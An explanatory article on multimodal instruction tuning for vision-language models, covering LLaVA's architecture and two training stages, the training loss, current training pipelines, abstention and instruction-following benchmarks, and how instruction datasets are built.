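# Multimodal instruction tuning: teaching vision-language models to follow user intent, and why the quality and origin of the data matter

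## How a vision-language model is trained to follow instructions

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Multimodal instruction tuning is the part of its training that prepares it to respond to requests, such as explaining a road sign, finding the incorrect line on a receipt or suggesting what to cook from a photo of the food in a fridge. Developers collect many examples, each with an image, an instruction and a good response, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers it computes with) until it tends to produce similar responses. When the inputs are images, researchers also call the method visual instruction tuning.

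For a long time, computer vision researchers built a separate model for each task, such as drawing boxes around objects or writing captions, and the model's design fixed the task in advance, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recount in their survey *Visual Instruction Tuning towards General-Purpose Multimodal Model*. A user could not ask a captioning model for anything except a caption. Large language models, which work on text alone, could already switch between tasks when given written instructions, provided that developers had first fine-tuned them on instructions paired with responses. In April 2023, Liu, Li and colleagues applied this method to images in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, with a model named LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). Many open VLMs still share its basic layout.

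### From a picture to an answer

A typical VLM has a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. One photograph in LLaVA's training data shows people loading luggage into a black car in an underground garage. A user might supply this photograph and ask what type of vehicle it shows.

The vision encoder divides the photograph into a grid of small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that captures what the patch contains. Developers rarely train this part from scratch. Liu and colleagues took theirs from CLIP, a model OpenAI had already trained to match images with their captions.

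The language model can't use these vectors yet because it takes vectors that represent tokens (words or pieces of words), so the connector converts them. *LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model whose encoder produces 1,024 numbers per patch. Its language model takes vectors of 1,536 numbers, so a two-layer network converts each patch vector to that length. LLaVA used a simpler connector, a single matrix that multiplied each vector. Some connectors also reduce the number of vectors. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba, merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one.

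The converted vectors then join the vectors for the words of the question in the language model's input. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising an earlier Qwen model, describes the patch vectors as sitting in the context like the embedding of any other token. The language model then generates text as usual. It assigns a probability to every token that could come first, adds one to the answer, and repeats the calculation with that token included in the input, until it produces a marker that ends the response. Because the language model never receives the pixels, it cannot recover the shape of the car if the encoder and connector lose it.

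The connector can be much smaller than the models it connects. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a connector of 50 million parameters to join an encoder of about 400 million to a language model of 743 billion. A simple classifier that read only the connector's output could tell patches showing an object from patches showing background with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03 to that score. The image vectors did not resemble word vectors when they entered the language model. The cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector, which measures how closely their directions match, rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.91 by layer 77. In this system, the connector's output already held recognisable objects, and the language model turned them into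 something close to words. The study does not show whether this also happens when the language model is itself trained on images, because Lee and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

Some VLMs keep image vectors out of the text sequence. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), by the OpenMOSS team, describes a model whose text-processing layers never handle these vectors. Twelve additional layers, one in every four, draw information from them through cross-attention. This lets the model receive new video frames while it is replying. The instruction tuning that follows is the same as for models that put image vectors into the text sequence.

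### One training item

An instruction example consists of an image, an instruction, and the response the model should learn to give. In one short example, the image is the garage photograph, the instruction is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?", and the response is "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)."

Liu and colleagues attached other instructions to the same photograph. One is a question about the challenges the people face, and the response is a paragraph about fitting several suitcases and backpacks into one car while keeping the passengers comfortable and the driver's view clear. A text-only language model wrote these responses from captions and object positions. An example can also contain several rounds of questions and answers about one image. The image then accompanies the first question, and the model is trained to produce every answer.

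Instruction data can pair one photograph of people and luggage with several instructions, each calling for a different response. Training on these examples is meant to teach the model how a good response depends on the instruction. A caption dataset would pair the same photograph with a sentence about the people and luggage, regardless of what a user wanted to know.

### The training objective

During training the model does not write freely. The developers feed it the image, the instruction and the reference response, and compute how probable the model finds each token of that response in turn. The probability of the whole response is the product of these:

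p(response | image, instruction) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th response token, given the image, the instruction and the response tokens before it. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of this product, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

The training loss is summed only over the response tokens. The instruction tokens influence the probability of every response token, but predicting them doesn't count toward the loss, because the model's task is to answer questions rather than write them. LLaVA treats the end marker as part of the response, so the model also learns when to stop.

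To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose the reference response to the question about the vehicle has three tokens: "black", "SUV" and the end marker. The table gives the model's probabilities early in training and later on.

| Response token | Early probability | Early loss | Later probability | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| SUV | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
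| end marker | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| whole response | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

At first the product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1 and the loss is about 2.30. As the three probabilities rise, the product climbs to 0.54 and the loss drops to 0.62. If every token reached a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Most of the early loss comes from the end marker, the token with the lowest probability. Doubling its probability from 0.25 to 0.5 would cut the loss by 0.69, while raising the probability of "SUV" from 0.8 to 1 would cut it by only 0.22.

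This formula does not measure whether the response matches the image. If a response in the dataset describes the black car as red, the loss falls as the model becomes more confident in "red". The loss also falls if the model learns to guess the response from the question alone, without using the photograph. Because the objective rewards similarity to the examples, the model also learns their errors.

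Long responses contribute more tokens to the training loss than short ones. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to account for this when training *Molmo2*, a VLM family from the Allen Institute for AI whose data, code and weights are all public. Their examples ranged from multiple-choice questions with one-token answers to video captions of more than 4,000 tokens, so a small share of captions could dominate the loss and damage short answers. The team gave video captions a fixed weight of 0.1 and pointing tasks 0.2. For most other examples, they weighted each token by 4/√n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer, so a 400-token answer counts 20 times as much as a one-token answer instead of 400 times. The Qwen team also adopted a square-root rule, to balance text against multimodal data.

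### LLaVA's two stages

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two steps, an approach that much of the later work followed. They started with two pretrained models, the CLIP image encoder and the language model Vicuna, and an untrained connector between them.

The first stage trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. Liu and colleagues filtered these from a larger web collection by counting how often each noun phrase appeared in the captions. They skipped phrases that occurred fewer than three times and capped the number of captions they drew for very common ones. They paired each image with a randomly chosen request, such as "Provide a brief description of the given image", and used the original caption as the response. The parameters of the encoder and the language model were frozen, so training could lower the loss only by changing the connector until its output led the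 language model to assign the correct caption a high probability. Liu and colleagues liken this to training a visual tokenizer, which converts images into units the language model can process.

The second stage trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples, with the encoder still frozen. The examples included conversations, detailed descriptions and questions that require reasoning. The model could learn from them which part of a picture is relevant to a request, how long an answer should be and when to make an inference instead of listing objects. The first stage took about four hours on eight A100 processors, and the second took about ten.

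Both stages improved performance. When Liu and colleagues skipped the first and trained directly on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 85.8%. Without the second stage, visual instruction tuning, LLaVA's score as judged by GPT-4 fell from 85.1 to 21.5, even though Vicuna already followed written instructions well.

A language model that can already follow instructions in text can evidently apply much of that ability to images through the connector alone. Lee and colleagues trained a connector on 131,072 conversations about images but skipped the usual second step of training the language model, GLM-5.2. The combined system correctly answered 56.8% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level problems with pictures, against 42.3% when they withheld the images. The images helped less on BLINK tasks that require comparing several of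 them. Accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.6%, and nearly half of the responses contained no usable answer. All the training conversations had concerned single images.

The same experiment had a side effect that is perhaps more telling. GLM-5.2 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Lee and colleagues left the reasoning section empty in every training response. After training, the system largely stopped reasoning, although the language model's parameters had not changed. The connector had learned to produce vectors that steered the language model towards immediate answers. Nobody had intended to teach this, but the connector learned from the format of the responses as well as their content.

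### Pre-training, preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Of the training methods related to instruction tuning, pre-training on captions is the hardest to distinguish from it. Both can use the same loss. LLaVA's first stage also presents captions as answers to requests, but every request asks for a brief description, so the model can learn to produce the captions without using the wording of the requests. Instruction tuning differs in its data, which pairs varied instructions with responses that depend on them.

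Preference tuning instead uses pairs of responses to the same request, with a judgement about which is better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning, as in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents a text-only language model. SFT is the general name for training on reference responses, and instruction tuning is one kind of SFT.

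In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating a reference response. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Lee and colleagues used this to restore the reasoning that their instruction tuning had suppressed. They turned mathematics problems into images and had the model try each one eight times. An attempt received 0.25 for the right format, 0.25 for containing some reasoning and 0.5 for a correct answer. If three attempts score 1.0 and five score 0.5, the average is about 0.69, so training makes the three above the average more likely and the five below it less likely.

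Instruction tuning needs good responses that a person or a model has already written. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a response that appears in no dataset, but only where a trustworthy score is available. It can also correct mistakes learned in earlier training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes using it partly to remove strong but mistaken assumptions that the model had absorbed during supervised fine-tuning. The team built tasks to provoke these errors, such as counting objects in counter-intuitive pictures and reading difficult clock faces.

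### Where instruction tuning sits in a current pipeline

Qwen3-VL went through seven steps, four of pre-training and three afterwards:

| Step | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 67 billion tokens | Train the connector alone, mainly on captions and text in images |
| Multimodal pre-training | About 1 trillion tokens | Train all three parts together |
| Long-context pre-training | About 1 trillion tokens | Handle longer documents and videos |
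| Ultra-long-context adaptation | 100 billion tokens | Handle inputs of up to 262,144 tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 1.2 million examples | Follow instructions |
| Distillation | Text-only responses from a stronger model | Improve reasoning in the smaller models |
| Reinforcement learning | About 30,000 queries for reasoning, plus general tasks | Improve reasoning, instruction-following and fit with human preferences |

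The alignment step here is almost the same as LLaVA's first stage. Fine-tuning, LLaVA's second stage, comes only after more than two trillion tokens of further pre-training, and two more kinds of training follow it. A third of the 1.2 million fine-tuning examples contain no image.

Other developers arrange the steps differently. Clark and colleagues skipped the connector-only step for Molmo2 and trained all parameters from the start on a mixture of captioning, pointing at objects and plain text. They then ran two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, the second a short one on longer inputs. MOSS-VL's training keeps the alignment step, then uses 7.6 million instruction examples and no reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning accounts for about 7% of its training tokens. Some developers have also begun to add instruction data earlier, as in the last pre-training step of MOSS-VL and the long-context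 step of Qwen3-VL. A model described as not yet instruction-tuned may therefore already have been trained on some instruction data.

Some recent results raise the question of whether this stage needs image examples at all. *Mage-VL* (2026) replaced visual fine-tuning with text-only instruction data in mathematics and code, then went straight to reinforcement learning on images. This approach averaged 54.28% over 24 image benchmarks, better than the standard pipeline used for comparison. *DecoupleMix* (Xie, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) built a model on a language model that already followed text instructions, gave it multimodal pre-training and tested it before any multimodal instruction tuning. The model matched the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL of the same size, with both averaging 62.5 over 16 benchmarks.

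These results weaken the case that visual instruction tuning improves accuracy, but they are less relevant to its original purpose of teaching models to follow instructions. Xie and colleagues put benchmarks in multiple-choice form where they could, so that scores would depend less on following free-form instructions. A model that reliably picks the right option may still handle open-ended requests badly.

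Almost all of this detail comes from developers who chose to publish it. Xie and colleagues note that the data recipes of proprietary models remain largely undisclosed, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how open AI developers are, found that companies disclose the least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. Clark and colleagues observe that the strongest open-weight VLMs, whose weights are available to download, either learn from synthetic data that proprietary models produced or leave their data or recipe undisclosed. Outsiders cannot tell how many instruction examples the most widely used commercial systems were trained on, who or what wrote the responses, or how anyone checked them.

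## What it means for such a model to follow a user's intent

Researchers often say that instruction tuning "aligns" a VLM, but they use the word for different things. Liu and colleagues call LLaVA's first training stage "feature alignment", meaning that the connector learns to produce vectors the language model can use. In the same paper, they also describe the broader goal of an assistant "aligned with human intent". A model can have aligned features and still fail to follow a user's intent.

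### Four senses of alignment

Alignment can refer to feature alignment, but also to the form of a response, the purpose behind a request, or limits on harm. *MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to know what an object (a hammer) is and how to use it, with the answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read.

Feature alignment is enough for the model to recognise the hammer. To get the format right, the model must return valid JSON with both pieces of information instead of a paragraph. Serving the user's purpose may take more than a correct answer, since "Use it to drive nails" won't help much if the user has never held a hammer. Limits on harm would matter if the user asked how to injure someone with it.

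Liu and colleagues showed LLaVA a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi and asked, "What is unusual about this image?" They put the same question to BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, two earlier VLMs trained on images and text but not on visual instructions. BLIP-2 produced a caption instead of an answer, "a man is sitting on the back of a yellow cab". It had recognised the man and the cab, so the image information had clearly reached its language model. LLaVA identified the ironing and explained why people don't usually do it there.

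### Requests without a straightforward answer

Some photographs do not contain the answer to a user's question. The object the user asked about may be hidden, too small to make out or missing. The useful response is then to explain what can't be seen, even though the user asked for a number or a colour.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested whether models decline unanswerable questions, using VAD-R, a set of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. Given an image and a question, with no hint that they could decline, the eight open-source models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the three closed models 16.3%. When asked instead whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, the models said no for 78.0% and 94.9% of these questions, respectively. Part of the rise came from a greater readiness to say no,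 because the models now also rejected 23% and 32% of the answerable questions.

Even so, the models seem to hold relevant information that they don't use. He and Chen examined the internal vectors of a small Qwen model just before it began to write, and found a direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging answerability. The same direction separated them almost as well when the model was just answering, with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. He and Chen suspect that training overwhelmingly rewards giving an answer. LLaVA's data fits this explanation because Liu and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers for its conversation examples, so those examples never showed a model declining to answer.

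A model can also fail by declining to answer questions it should answer. *VisionTrap* (2025) prompted LLaVA to mark a question as unanswerable only when appropriate. LLaVA gave that label to 96.7% of the unanswerable questions and 97.2% of the answerable ones. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless the test also includes answerable questions.

Questions with a false premise are a related problem. If a user asks what colour the woman's umbrella is and she has no umbrella, naming any colour would fit the request, but the user needs to hear that there is no umbrella. The closest test of this is probably MM-UPD, a multiple-choice test that *Dr. No* (2026) used to study abstention. One part contains questions that do not fit their images, each paired with an answerable version. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the answerable version and abstains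 on the other. However, He and Chen could predict with 74.7% accuracy which items in this part were unanswerable from the image alone. The test's makers had paired questions with random images from different sources, which left clues.

Developers can include such cases in the training data. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) collected requests to point at things that were not in the picture, so that their Molmo models, the predecessors of Molmo2, could learn to handle such requests.

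Ambiguous requests are harder to test. A user who photographs a carton of milk and asks "Can I use this?" may be worried about the date, an allergy or a recipe. The model could guess, cover the likely meanings or ask. A training example contains one response, so it usually teaches one of these choices. Benchmark builders tend to remove such cases. For *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people edit the test items to resolve ambiguities. This makes scoring fairer, but we can learn little from the scores about how models handle unclear requests.

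Requests can also be clear and answerable but harmful, and instruction data affects what a model refuses as well.

### What LLaVA's first tests measured

Liu and colleagues built one of the first tests of whether a VLM follows instructions. They took 30 images from COCO, a public collection of annotated photographs, and generated three questions for each: one conversational, one asking for a detailed description and one requiring reasoning. LLaVA answered the 90 questions from the images. A text-only version of GPT-4 answered them from the true captions and the positions of the objects, to give an approximate upper limit on performance.

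GPT-4 then rated both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LLaVA's score is its rating as a percentage of the reference answer's rating, so a 6 against an 8 would give 75. The table compares versions of LLaVA trained on different instruction data.

| Instruction data | Conversation | Description | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
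| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Descriptions and reasoning only | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| All three types | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |

Most of the gain came from having any instruction data at all. Oddly, the model trained only on conversations did worse on conversational questions than the model trained without them. The second model had more training data, about 100,000 examples compared with 58,000. It had also learned from longer responses, and the judge gave credit for detail. Either difference could explain the result, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

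A second test used 24 images that were more varied, including memes, paintings and sketches, with 60 questions and descriptions prepared by hand. LLaVA scored 67.3 overall, BLIP-2 38.1 and OpenFlamingo 19.1. LLaVA and BLIP-2 were almost level on conversational questions, at 57.3 and 54.6. LLaVA's lead over BLIP-2 came from descriptions and especially from reasoning, where LLaVA scored 81.7 and BLIP-2 scored 32.9. The three models also differ in design, so instruction tuning may not account for the whole gap.

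These scores are only rough measures. With 30 questions of each type in the first test, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, although a jump from 21.5 to 73.8 is too large to explain that way. GPT-4, the judge, never saw the images, so if LLaVA mentioned a real object that was missing from the captions, GPT-4 could not distinguish it from a hallucination, a detail the image does not support. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score the same answers three times, the overall result varied by only about 0.3 points, but this consistency does not show that the scores were accurate.

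The larger problem is that the questions in the first test came from the same pipeline as the training data. GPT-4 wrote training responses, supplied the reference answers and graded the results, so a model could score well partly by sounding like GPT-4. The scores are strong evidence that instruction tuning turned a captioning system into one that answers questions, but much weaker evidence that its answers were accurate.

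### How researchers measure instruction following now

Newer tests break a request into constraints, such as a word limit or a required opening phrase, and check each one. *MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has 400 prompts with several layers of instructions. Ding and colleagues reported that nearly all models already scored above 80% on existing tests of this kind, and built a harder one called MM-IFEval.

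In 300 of the benchmark's 400 questions, the tested model must write about an image while following an average of 5.1 constraints. A program checks exact requirements such as word counts, which language models judge poorly. A judge model checks simple requirements that no fixed rule captures, such as using a word or one of its synonyms twice. For tone and style, the judge compares the response with one the tested model wrote without the constraint. The remaining 100 questions have one correct answer that depends on details of the image, such as which letters remain visible when the right half of a poster is covered.

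GPT-4o, the best model in the study, scored 71.5 on the writing questions and 44.0 on the image-dependent ones. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best open model, scored 53.4 and 43.0. GPT-4o's large lead in following written constraints shrank to one point when the answer depended on seeing the picture accurately.

He, Ju and colleagues argue that tests of written constraints mostly measure the language model. A four-line poem about the wrong scene still has four lines. Their test, VC-IFEval, uses constraints that depend on the image, such as describing only what the pedestrians are doing. Each model responds twice, with and without the image, and its score is the average of two results:

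score = (share of responses that meet the constraints + share of cases where the image improved the response) / 2

A model that met the constraints 80% of the time but benefited from the image only 50% of the time would score 65%. GPT-4o judges both parts, and people agreed with it on 90% of the constraint violations and 92% of the comparisons they checked. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a leading open model, scored 67.3%.

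*MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) needs no judge because its 1,279 test items, in English and Chinese, contain only constraints that a program can check. This makes scores easy to reproduce, but training on similar constraints can raise them without teaching the broader skill. After reinforcement learning on 13,547 examples from the same pipeline, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 10.6 points on the new test and about 3 on MM-IFEval. On MM-IFEval's image-dependent questions, its score rose from 51 to 52, a difference of one question.

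Researchers have found the same weakness in text-only models. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that most models overfit to a small set of checkable constraints, and that many constraints from real users can't be easily verified. For example, no simple program can decide whether a caption sounds "less formal but still respectful". Researchers are also extending these tests to new inputs such as video, for which *VCIFBench* (2026) covers 20 types of task and 40 types of constraint.

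### Benchmark answers and answers for people

Tests of general ability also measure the form of a model's answers, often unintentionally. Xiao and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the right content but got no credit because the scoring program could not extract it from the response. For example, a model might locate an object correctly but write the coordinates in a layout the program could not read.

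Developers can avoid these losses by training on public academic datasets, whose answers already have the expected form. But Deitke and colleagues found that this form often suits users badly. The answers are usually very short, while a person who asks what a chart shows would probably prefer a sentence. The answers also have quirks from the way each dataset was made. One dataset of questions about documents requires the exact wording of the page, and another about charts requires numbers without commas.

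To fix this, Deitke and colleagues marked the academic questions with style tags. During training, a question from the dataset VQA v2.0 begins with "vqa2:", and the model learns to answer in that dataset's style when the tag is present. Questions meant to resemble ordinary use have no tag. The researchers used tags when running benchmarks and left them out when people compared the models' responses. The same model could therefore give one-word answers on a benchmark and fuller answers to users.

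Experiments with Molmo show how far benchmark scores and user preferences can diverge. A version trained only on academic data averaged 72.5 on 11 benchmarks, not far below the standard version's 76.9, but it won only 17% of human comparisons against the standard version, excluding ties. Part of the difference in preference may come from the setup, since this version had learned from tagged questions and people tested it without tags.

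One part of the training data consisted of questions that people wrote about images, with answers they had checked and corrected. Removing it lowered the benchmark average by just 0.1, but the resulting model won only 40% of human comparisons. A team that looked only at benchmarks might have concluded that these examples were not worth paying for.

### Whether instruction following is mainly a language skill

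Keeping to a word limit, or answering a question instead of describing the scene, has little to do with pictures, so a model might learn much of this from text, which takes less compute to train on.

*MLAN* (Tu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on two VLMs built on language models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every training set had 186,000 examples from the same two sources, and only the share of text-only examples changed. Two mixtures followed the proportions used to train LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian-1. The third, also called MLAN, had three-quarters text-only examples. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

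| Mixture | Text-only share | Training tokens | Vision average, 3B / 8B | Text average, 3B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6% | 117 million | 57.5 / 59.5 | 58.7 / 65.5 |
| Cambrian-1 | 25% | 101 million | 58.6 / 62.6 | 63.2 / 67.8 |
| MLAN | 75% | 60 million | 59.1 / 62.3 | 64.5 / 71.6 |

MLAN roughly matched the best vision scores and had the best text scores, using about half as many tokens as the LLaVA-1.5 mixture. It needed fewer because it included fewer images, each of which takes up 576 tokens.

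Image examples still mattered for vision performance. When Tu and colleagues tuned the 3B model on text alone, its average vision score was 47.0, compared with 57.6 when they used image examples alone. Vision scores peaked with a mixture of the two, then declined slightly as the share of text grew.

The tests also favoured skills that text can teach. Before tuning, the models answered every question "yes" or every question "no" on two of the five vision benchmarks, so some of the later gain came from learning to respond properly. All the benchmarks used short-answer, multiple-choice, or true-or-false questions. Tu and colleagues did not test captioning or reading text in images, where a text-heavy mixture might do worse.

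MM-IFEval separates the two skills more clearly. Ding and colleagues tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 23,000 examples with many written constraints. Its score rose from 42.7 to 57.0 on the writing questions but slipped from 40 to 38 on the image-dependent ones. LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the LLaVA line, showed the same pattern. Following the form of a request seems to be largely a language skill that carries over to images. Training on written constraints did not improve the separate skill of applying an instruction to what a picture shows.

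### The limits of imitation

Even filtered reference responses contain errors that a model can copy. Ding and colleagues had another VLM, InternVL2.5-78B, write the responses for their training data. It could not always satisfy every constraint, so they kept responses that met at least 80% of them. A response that met four constraints out of five could stay in the dataset, and training would then encourage the new model to break the fifth. He, Ju and colleagues used a similar pipeline and had people check 200 examples. The checkers judged 84% valid, meaning the response met at least 83% of its constraints.

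Supervised tuning also cannot directly show a model which responses to avoid, but preference training can help. Ding and colleagues built preference pairs using their existing responses as the better ones. For the worse ones, they removed the constraints from each instruction and had Qwen2-VL-7B answer what was left. A response written without a word limit will often exceed it, so the pair shows the model what the limit requires.

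On IFEval, a text-only test of instruction following, LLaVA-NeXT scored 50.7 before training, 56.3 after supervised tuning and 69.1 after preference training. Ding and colleagues conclude that preference training is clearly better, but on MM-IFEval, their own test with images, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other for both models they trained. Preference training did have fewer side effects on Qwen2-VL-7B, whose average on eight general image benchmarks fell from 72.3 to 70.7 after supervised tuning but was 72.4 after preference training.

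The advantage was larger when the constraints depended on the image. He, Ju and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VC-IFEval from 57.3 to 63.0 with supervised tuning and to 66.1 with preference training. LLaVA-NeXT's score rose from 50.1 to 53.3 with supervised tuning and to 60.2 with preference training.

Preference training still depends on the quality of its examples. In the same study, both human annotators favoured the supposedly better response in only 80% of the 200 pairs checked. The model also learns only from the difference between the two responses in a pair, so if both describe a black car as red, the comparison doesn't train it to say "black".

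## How instruction datasets are built

Captioned photographs were plentiful long before instruction tuning, but few datasets recorded people asking about a picture and getting a useful answer. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to how long such data takes to create and how hard the task is to define for crowd workers. Dataset builders have therefore made most instruction data from existing labels and captions, usually with a language model's help. Less often, they have paid people to write about images from scratch. The datasets differ in who or what wrote the responses and whether the writer could see the picture.

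### Templates for labelled datasets

The earliest multimodal instruction datasets reused labelled data that computer vision researchers had collected for single tasks. This data already included correct answers, so builders only had to add instructions. *MultiInstruct* (Xu, Shen and Huang, 2022), which appeared four months before LLaVA, did this for 62 tasks drawn from 21 datasets.

Two language-processing experts wrote five instructions for each task, with slots for the details, and read each other's instructions to check that the wording alone identified the task. One instruction is "Generate a caption for", followed by a slot for a region of the picture. A program fills the slot with the coordinates of a box from the dataset, and the caption a person wrote for that box becomes the response. During training, the program picks one of the five wordings at random.

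Xu and colleagues wanted to know how much a model's results depend on the wording. For each task, they tested the model with all five instructions and calculated:

sensitivity = standard deviation of the five scores / mean of the five scores

A model's sensitivity to instruction wording is the standard deviation of its scores across different wordings of the same task, divided by their mean, then averaged over tasks. For example, hypothetical scores of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 on one task have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7.1, so the sensitivity is 0.14. A model that ignored irrelevant changes in wording would have a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity tended to fall as researchers trained on more tasks and on more instructions per task, which is a good reason to write several templates instead of one.

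*InstructBLIP* (2023) converted public datasets into instructions, using 10 to 15 templates per task. According to *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), the notes from a conference tutorial, it converted 26 datasets, trained on 13 and kept the other 13 to test the model on unfamiliar data. The most common defect of this method is that the trained model copies the terse answers in academic datasets. To limit this, *InstructBLIP* included "short" or "briefly" in some of the templates for short-answer datasets, so that the model could learn to be brief when asked.

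The MultiInstruct researchers and a larger team later expanded the method in *Vision-Flan* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which contains 187 tasks and 1,664,261 examples, with at most 10,000 from each task. The tasks range from naming an aircraft's manufacturer to identifying the painter of a still life. One example pairs a medical scan with the question "Does the patient have a central line placed?" and the response "Yes". Seven computer science graduate students prepared the data under two senior researchers. When the team created a new task by recombining existing labels, its members solved 20 items by hand and accepted the task only if their answers matched the labels. This check catches badly designed tasks, but not occasional wrong labels in the original dataset.

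Vision-Flan's strength is its range of skills, with answers that mostly come from people. The model trained on it did better than LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA's successor, on several multiple-choice tests, but scored 38.5 against LLaVA-1.5's 70.7 on LLaVA-Bench, Liu and colleagues' GPT-4-graded test of open-ended answers. Xu and colleagues then trained the Vision-Flan model briefly on 1,000 of LLaVA's GPT-4-written examples. Its LLaVA-Bench score rose to 78.3, while its score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, slipped from 69.8 to 67.6. Because GPT-4 also graded LLaVA-Bench, the gain probably overstates the improvement for users. Still, the 1,000 examples seem to have changed how the model answered much more than what it could recognise.

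### A teacher that reads captions

Liu and colleagues generated LLaVA's instruction data, usually called LLaVA-Instruct, with a teacher model, GPT-4, that could not process images, so they gave it text descriptions instead. For one photograph of people loading luggage in an underground garage, they used five captions and a list of boxes around objects that were already in the COCO dataset. Each box has a label and four numbers that give its position as fractions of the image's width and height. One person's box runs from 0.681 to 0.774 across the picture and from 0.242 to 0.694 down it.

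GPT-4 also received a few examples of the kind of output the researchers wanted. These were the only part of the dataset that people wrote specially for it. Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4 produce three kinds of material:

- **Conversations.** GPT-4 wrote questions about the objects, their number, their positions and what people were doing, with answers in the tone of someone looking at the photograph.
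- **Detailed descriptions.** The researchers picked a request at random from a prepared list, and GPT-4 wrote a long description in reply.
- **Reasoning.** GPT-4 wrote a question that required an inference and answered it step by step.

Most of the details in the garage responses can be traced to the text. One caption mentions a black vehicle and another an underground parking area. The vehicle is an SUV in two captions and a van in a third, and GPT-4 called it an SUV. No caption gives the number of people, so the description of three people, on the left, in the middle and on the right, presumably comes from the bounding boxes. The reasoning answer elaborates on a caption about people trying to fit all their luggage into the car.

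Repeating this over many COCO images produced 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning items. ChatGPT also wrote some examples in early trials, but GPT-4's data was consistently better, for instance on spatial reasoning. The method needed almost no human writing and gave the model full sentences to imitate, which labelled datasets rarely provided.

The typical defect is a confident statement about something the text doesn't cover. None of the five captions gives the colour of a suitcase, so GPT-4 would have to guess the answer if it wrote a question about that. *To See is to Believe* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) collects examples from LLaVA-Instruct in which GPT-4 got details such as colours and locations wrong. Guesses look the same as facts in these responses because they are all written as though GPT-4 had seen the photograph.

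One remedy is to give the teacher more text. Deitke and colleagues had a text-only model write 214,000 question-answer pairs from captions many times longer than COCO's. Another is to start with text and generate the image from it. For charts, tables and documents, Deitke and colleagues had one language model write a program that draws the image. A second model wrote questions about the image from the program alone, since the program contains every number and word in the image. This produced 255,000 images and 2.3 million question-answer pairs.

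Molmo's training data also includes 826,000 clock-reading examples made in a similar way. A program drew watch faces set to random times, so each image came with the correct time. The skill carried over to real images. On three sets of clock images from photographs and a film, one of the smaller Molmo models read the time correctly in 68.2% of cases, compared with 2.7% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for a model built only to read clocks. These results are from 2024 and may not hold for newer commercial models. They do show that developers can teach a model a skill that the leading models of the time lacked, provided that a program can supply the answers.

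### A teacher that sees the image

Once GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, became available, dataset builders could give the teacher model the image itself. Wang and colleagues gave it 110,000 images from LVIS, a dataset with unusually detailed object labels, along with the objects' bounding boxes. GPT-4V wrote 110,000 conversations and 110,000 descriptions, which make up LVIS-Instruct4V.

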